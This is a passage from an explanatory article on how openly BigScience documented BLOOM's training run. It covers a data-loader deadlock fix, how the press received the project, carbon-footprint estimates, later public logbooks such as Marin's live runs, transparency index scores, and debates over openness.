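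Daniel Hesslow, another member of the team, used the traces to locate the deadlock in PyTorch's data loader, which prepares text for the model. The loader's helper processes run in parallel, and under unlucky timing they could block one another. PyTorch's developers had supposedly fixed the bug, but other users confirmed in recent comments that it was still there.

The team used the fallback from the 13B chronicle, which was to load the data without helpers. Doing this for the training data would have slowed each GPU by 5 trillion operations per second, about 3% of its speed, and added a day and a half to the rest of the run. They therefore did it only for the validation data, which the program read far less often, and kept two helpers for training. This removed the deadlock where it had occurred but did not fix the bug.

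stas00 linked to two further accounts of the incident, a summary in the chronicle and "the full discussion" on Hugging Face's Slack. Outsiders could read only the summary, so they could not necessarily learn which other explanations the team had considered and rejected.

The public code also lagged behind the code used for training. Bekman had edited the copy on Jean Zay directly, so training was already using the workaround on 18 May. A colleague approved the change but suggested making it optional, and Bekman added that setting a week later. The change reached the main public version on 31 May, so anyone who downloaded that version in the intervening 13 days got a program that could still hang in the same place.

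## How was the openness received, and did other developers follow it?

Journalists and researchers who welcomed BLOOM in 2022 mostly praised BigScience for giving the model away, and few discussed the live record of its training. Nature published Gibney's *Open-source language AI challenges big tech's models* (2022) on 22 June, while readers could still watch the run, but the article does not mention the charts or the Twitter account. In it, Thomas Wolf called access to the model essential for responsible machine learning. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, said it was "long overdue" that the technology reached the open-source world.

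### Praise for the model and praise for the process

The press treated free access and the number of languages as the main news. MIT Technology Review's *Inside a radical new project to democratize AI* (2022) described ease of access as BLOOM's "biggest selling point". It also reported that BigScience had put recordings of its meetings online. It mentioned Meta's logbook for OPT-175B but not BigScience's own chronicles. A widely syndicated news story, which WHYY ran under the title *As AI language skills grow, so do scientists' concerns*, presented the 46 languages as the main breakthrough. BigScience's *Press* page lists 19 items, including that story at four outlets, and none of the headlines refers to the public training run.

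Alberto Romero praised the project most strongly, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *BLOOM Is the Most Important AI Model of the Decade*. He admired BigScience's values and its challenge to large companies, and quoted its ethical charter at length. The passage he quoted on transparency is about conferences, webinars and popular science, not training logs.

TechTalks' *BLOOM can set a new culture for AI research* (2022) praised the process most clearly, describing the team as "completely transparent about the entire process". It cited the meeting notes, discussions, code and logs, and expressed hope that this would set a standard for the industry. It overstated how open the discussions were, since many took place on BigScience's closed Slack. InfoQ reported that the logs had been public throughout but did not assess their value. It featured a reader's question about the hardware needed to run the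 finished model, taken from a Twitter thread with Wolf.

BLOOM's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats Hugging Face's claim that the model was "trained in complete transparency", but the OECD says it does not vet or endorse the tools in the catalogue.

Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's centre for research on large models, told MIT Technology Review that BigScience had done a "phenomenal" job of building a community. Liang did not expect the project to have much effect, because "OpenAI and Google and Microsoft are still blazing ahead".

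### Engineers and carbon researchers as readers

Engineers planning a large run were the most obvious audience for the chronicles. For them, Stas Bekman keeps a list, ML Engineering's *Publicly available training LLM/VLM logbooks* (2024). In February 2024 it had six entries:

- BigScience's trials of 2021
- BLOOM
- Meta's OPT-175B
- GLM-130B, a Chinese model with a logbook in English and Mandarin
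- IDEFICS-80B, a Hugging Face model that handles images as well as text
- BloombergGPT, a model for finance

BigScience or Hugging Face produced half of them. Bekman's guide to training also grew out of this work. In its description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, he says he gained his initial know-how from training runs that others had "entrusted" to him. The guide therefore passed lessons from BLOOM to other engineers, although neither the list nor the guide shows how many used them.

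Engineers could work from the chronicles, the README and the training script. To measure the run's environmental impact, researchers needed to know what hardware it used and how long it ran. A full account also required information that the public logs did not contain.

The carbon study is the best-documented use. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, divided the emissions into three parts:

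| Part | Calculation | Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Where the figures came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for active GPUs | 1,082,990 GPU-hours × 0.4 kW × 57 g per kWh | 24.7 | Run totals, the chip's rated power and the French grid |
| Idle consumption | 256,646 kWh × 57 g per kWh | 14.6 | Power measurements on Jean Zay |
| Manufacture of the equipment | About 0.056 kg per server-hour and 0.003 kg per GPU-hour | 11.2 | Outside estimates, plus equipment lifetime and usage from IDRIS |
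| Total | | 50.5 | |

Anyone could have used the public record to calculate the training emissions reported in "Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM" that came from powering the GPUs. Running 384 GPUs for 117 days at 0.4 kilowatts each produces 24.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent at the local grid's carbon intensity. Estimating emissions from the supercomputer's idle power use required access to the machine, where the researchers measured power use with the hardware off, idle and training. One of the three researchers worked at Hugging Face, and IDRIS staff helped with the study.

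Readers can also use the published measurements to check the study's emissions estimate. The system drew about 200 kilowatts in total during training. Over the 2,838 hours that the study gives for the run, this comes to about 568,000 kWh, or 32 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, but the two electricity items in the study's table add up to 39 tonnes. The study's figure is probably higher because the researchers assumed the chips always drew their maximum rated power, which they acknowledge is an upper bound.

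Luccioni and colleagues also used records of computing jobs to estimate emissions from the trials. The failed 104-billion-parameter model accounted for 15.2 tonnes, or 23% of the electricity emissions from all of BigScience's computing. The final, successful run accounted for only 37%, so a study limited to that run would have missed almost two-thirds of the total.

Other researchers have reused BLOOM's figures for comparison. In *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's researchers put BLOOM at 27 tonnes and OPT-175B at 82, but attributed the figures partly to different electricity grids and recalculated both with the US average of 385 grams per kWh. Scaling the two figures accordingly gives:

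- BLOOM: 27 × 385 / 57 ≈ 182 tonnes
- OPT-175B: 82 × 385 / 231 ≈ 137 tonnes

The order is reversed, so BLOOM owed its low emissions to French electricity and not to economical training.

BLOOM's published figures also showed that outside estimates can be far off. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates BLOOM's carbon emissions at 220 tonnes, while published figures range from 50 to 80. The researchers attributed the gap to their assumptions about where the training took place and how the electricity was generated. They could compare their estimate of 15,000 tonnes for OpenAI's GPT-4 only with another estimate.

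### Later logbooks

Meta trained OPT-175B between November 2021 and January 2022 and released its logbook with the code in May 2022, so outsiders could read about the difficulties only after Meta knew the outcome. The OPT run ended before BLOOM's began, so Meta cannot have been imitating BLOOM's live record. BloombergGPT's developers described their training run in a section of the finished paper. Hugging Face published a "learning log" and training chronicles for IDEFICS-80B. BigScience had also used the term "chronicles", but Hugging Face had coordinated BigScience, so the shared term is weak evidence of influence on anyone else.

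Other projects published different parts of the training process. A 2026 article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月*, groups BLOOM with EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and LLM360 because their developers released data, code, logs or intermediate checkpoints as well as weights.

Common definitions of openness don't require a logbook. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-source model as one released with its weights, training data and code, and gives Pythia, OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Marin as examples. A developer could meet this definition by publishing everything at the end of a project. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, seven months after BLOOM's release.

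### Marin's live training runs

Marin has come closest to repeating what BigScience did. David Hall and Percy Liang started this "open lab" at Stanford University in 2024, two years after Liang doubted that BLOOM would change the field. The non-profit Open Athena now employs Marin's full-time engineers. Marin promises to share its code, data, experiments and mistakes "in real-time" and invites anyone to join its Discord server, so it makes more of its discussions public than BigScience did.

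| Run | Record | Public during training? | Faults included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Logbook | No, about four months later | Yes |
| BLOOM | Charts, logs, README, chronicles | Yes | Yes |
| Marin 8B | Retrospective with links to experiments | Retrospective written afterwards | Yes |
| Marin 32B | Progress report and retrospective | Yes | Yes |
| Marin 535B | Charts, run tracker, dashboard | Yes | Changes marked on the loss curve |

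In the *Marin 8B Retrospective*, Marin's engineers admitted errors that had done little visible harm. They had used settings from an older Llama model for the first 2.7 trillion tokens and at first calculated a running average of the parameters the wrong way round.

They also described a fault in the style of BigScience's chronicles. In a side experiment, the training loss crept upwards as they lowered the learning rate. Resetting the optimizer did not help, and neither did removing weight decay, which normally keeps parameters small. More detailed measurements showed that the values in the model's output layer were growing out of control. The engineers fixed this with z-loss, an extra penalty in the loss:

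L_z = 10⁻⁴ × (log Σ exp(zᵢ))²

Here zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, before the program converts the scores into probabilities. The penalty makes very large scores less likely. The team then made the penalty the default for future runs, and *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists it with the same weight in the design of the lab's largest model. But the default apparently did not carry over automatically. According to Huxiu, the engineers added the penalty to the new design only after small test models showed abnormal gradients.

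Marin's 32-billion-parameter run was harder. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team chose its settings hastily, ran into loss spikes and needed "much surgery" to finish. On most days one person kept the run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

The 535-billion-parameter run began in August 2026. Outsiders could follow it through charts, a tracker on the code-sharing site GitHub and a purpose-built dashboard. Hall described the run as almost boring, because the software recovered from hardware failures automatically and the team had not needed to set up an on-call pager.

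Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest open and live training run in history. Because Marin 535B is a mixture of experts, it uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token, far fewer than BLOOM's 176 billion. But it trained on 18 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active parameter per token:

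- BLOOM: 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³
- Marin 535B: 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴

By this measure, Marin's run was more than six times as large as BLOOM's.

Marin's team also published a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of prediction error, based on runs 300 times smaller. This let outsiders judge how well the developers understood their method, as well as whether the loss was falling. However, the team said it would keep improving the model during the run and treated the forecast as a lower bound on performance. Dial's loss curve marks two changes to the data mixture, two increases in text length and a change in how the GPUs exchanged data, so a better score than forecast would not necessarily confirm the method. Pretraining finished on 5 November, almost four weeks before the announced date.

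Huxiu names BLOOM as a forerunner of Marin, but Open Athena's announcement does not mention BigScience. Liang clearly knew of BigScience, and the two projects are closely similar, but this does not prove that Marin's developers took the idea from it.

### What the transparency index measures

Most large companies have not moved towards this kind of openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators covering the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use. In the first edition, in 2023, the average score was 37 and the highest was 54. Hugging Face scored well above the average for BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained further to follow instructions.

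The index does not directly measure whether developers document training as it happens. Its 2023 indicators on computing, for example, cover the amount of hardware, the length of training and the energy used. A company can disclose all of these in a short table after the run, without saying what went wrong.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average score rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to about 40 in 2025. The averages are not strictly comparable, because they changed many of the indicators and assessed some new companies. But they also found real reversals. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computation, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

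Meta had published a logbook for OPT-175B, but among the six companies assessed in all three editions, it fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025. OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Developers of open models also differed widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while the more influential DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Wan and colleagues concluded that scores mainly reflected how much priority each company gave to transparency.

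### Objections and replies

Cost limits what others can do with a public record. TechTalks put the price of each of BLOOM's GPUs at about $32,000, or $12.3 million for all 384, and questioned how BigScience would pay for larger models. Open Athena accepts that training near the frontier is beyond most academic laboratories, non-profits and even companies, so it lets researchers study a run that they could not afford themselves. Such runs still need funding. BLOOM depended on a French public grant, and Marin's largest run depended on a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, and Lori Huang.

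In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) defends openness more broadly, crediting much of the progress in machine learning to shared data, code and benchmarks, which also let outsiders audit the technology. Recht regrets the turn to closed development. The argument is strong for methods that others can test with few resources, but less conclusive for a run of a million GPU-hours, where outsiders can inspect the evidence but seldom produce their own.

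Openness has also not produced the best models. Leahy predicted in 2022 that BLOOM would be slightly weaker than other large models in English, because it had less English training data, but better in other languages. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) placed Marin's 67-billion-parameter Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer attributed the gap to immature open-source tools and a shortage of public data for the later stages of training, problems that other new laboratories had overcome by buying data and building private systems. On this account, the gap comes more from refusing to rely on closed resources than from publishing the work.

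Teven Le Scao, who co-led BLOOM's training, told MIT Technology Review that a single model would not "change the course of history", but that one good open model for research would have a strong long-term impact.

The dispute over whether publishing methods helps competitors continued into December 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the protection of "algorithmic secrets". Raschka responded in *Blog and Notes* that frontier models benefit greatly from publicly shared research. Both can be right, since a company may gain from other people's publications and still lose an advantage by publishing its own.

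In 2022, companies such as OpenAI were already citing the harmful language their models could produce as one reason to withhold models and code. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge objected that giving powerful technologies to everyone was reckless, because a few malicious users could do enormous damage. Le Scao replied that "Pandora's box is already wide open" and that researchers needed good conditions for studying the harms.

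These arguments apply much more directly to the weights than to the training record. Someone who wants to generate abusive text can use a finished model without knowing why its checkpoints were too large or its data loader froze. The chronicles are most useful to organisations that can afford hundreds of GPUs, so the concern about rivals is more relevant to publishing them than the concern about individual misuse.
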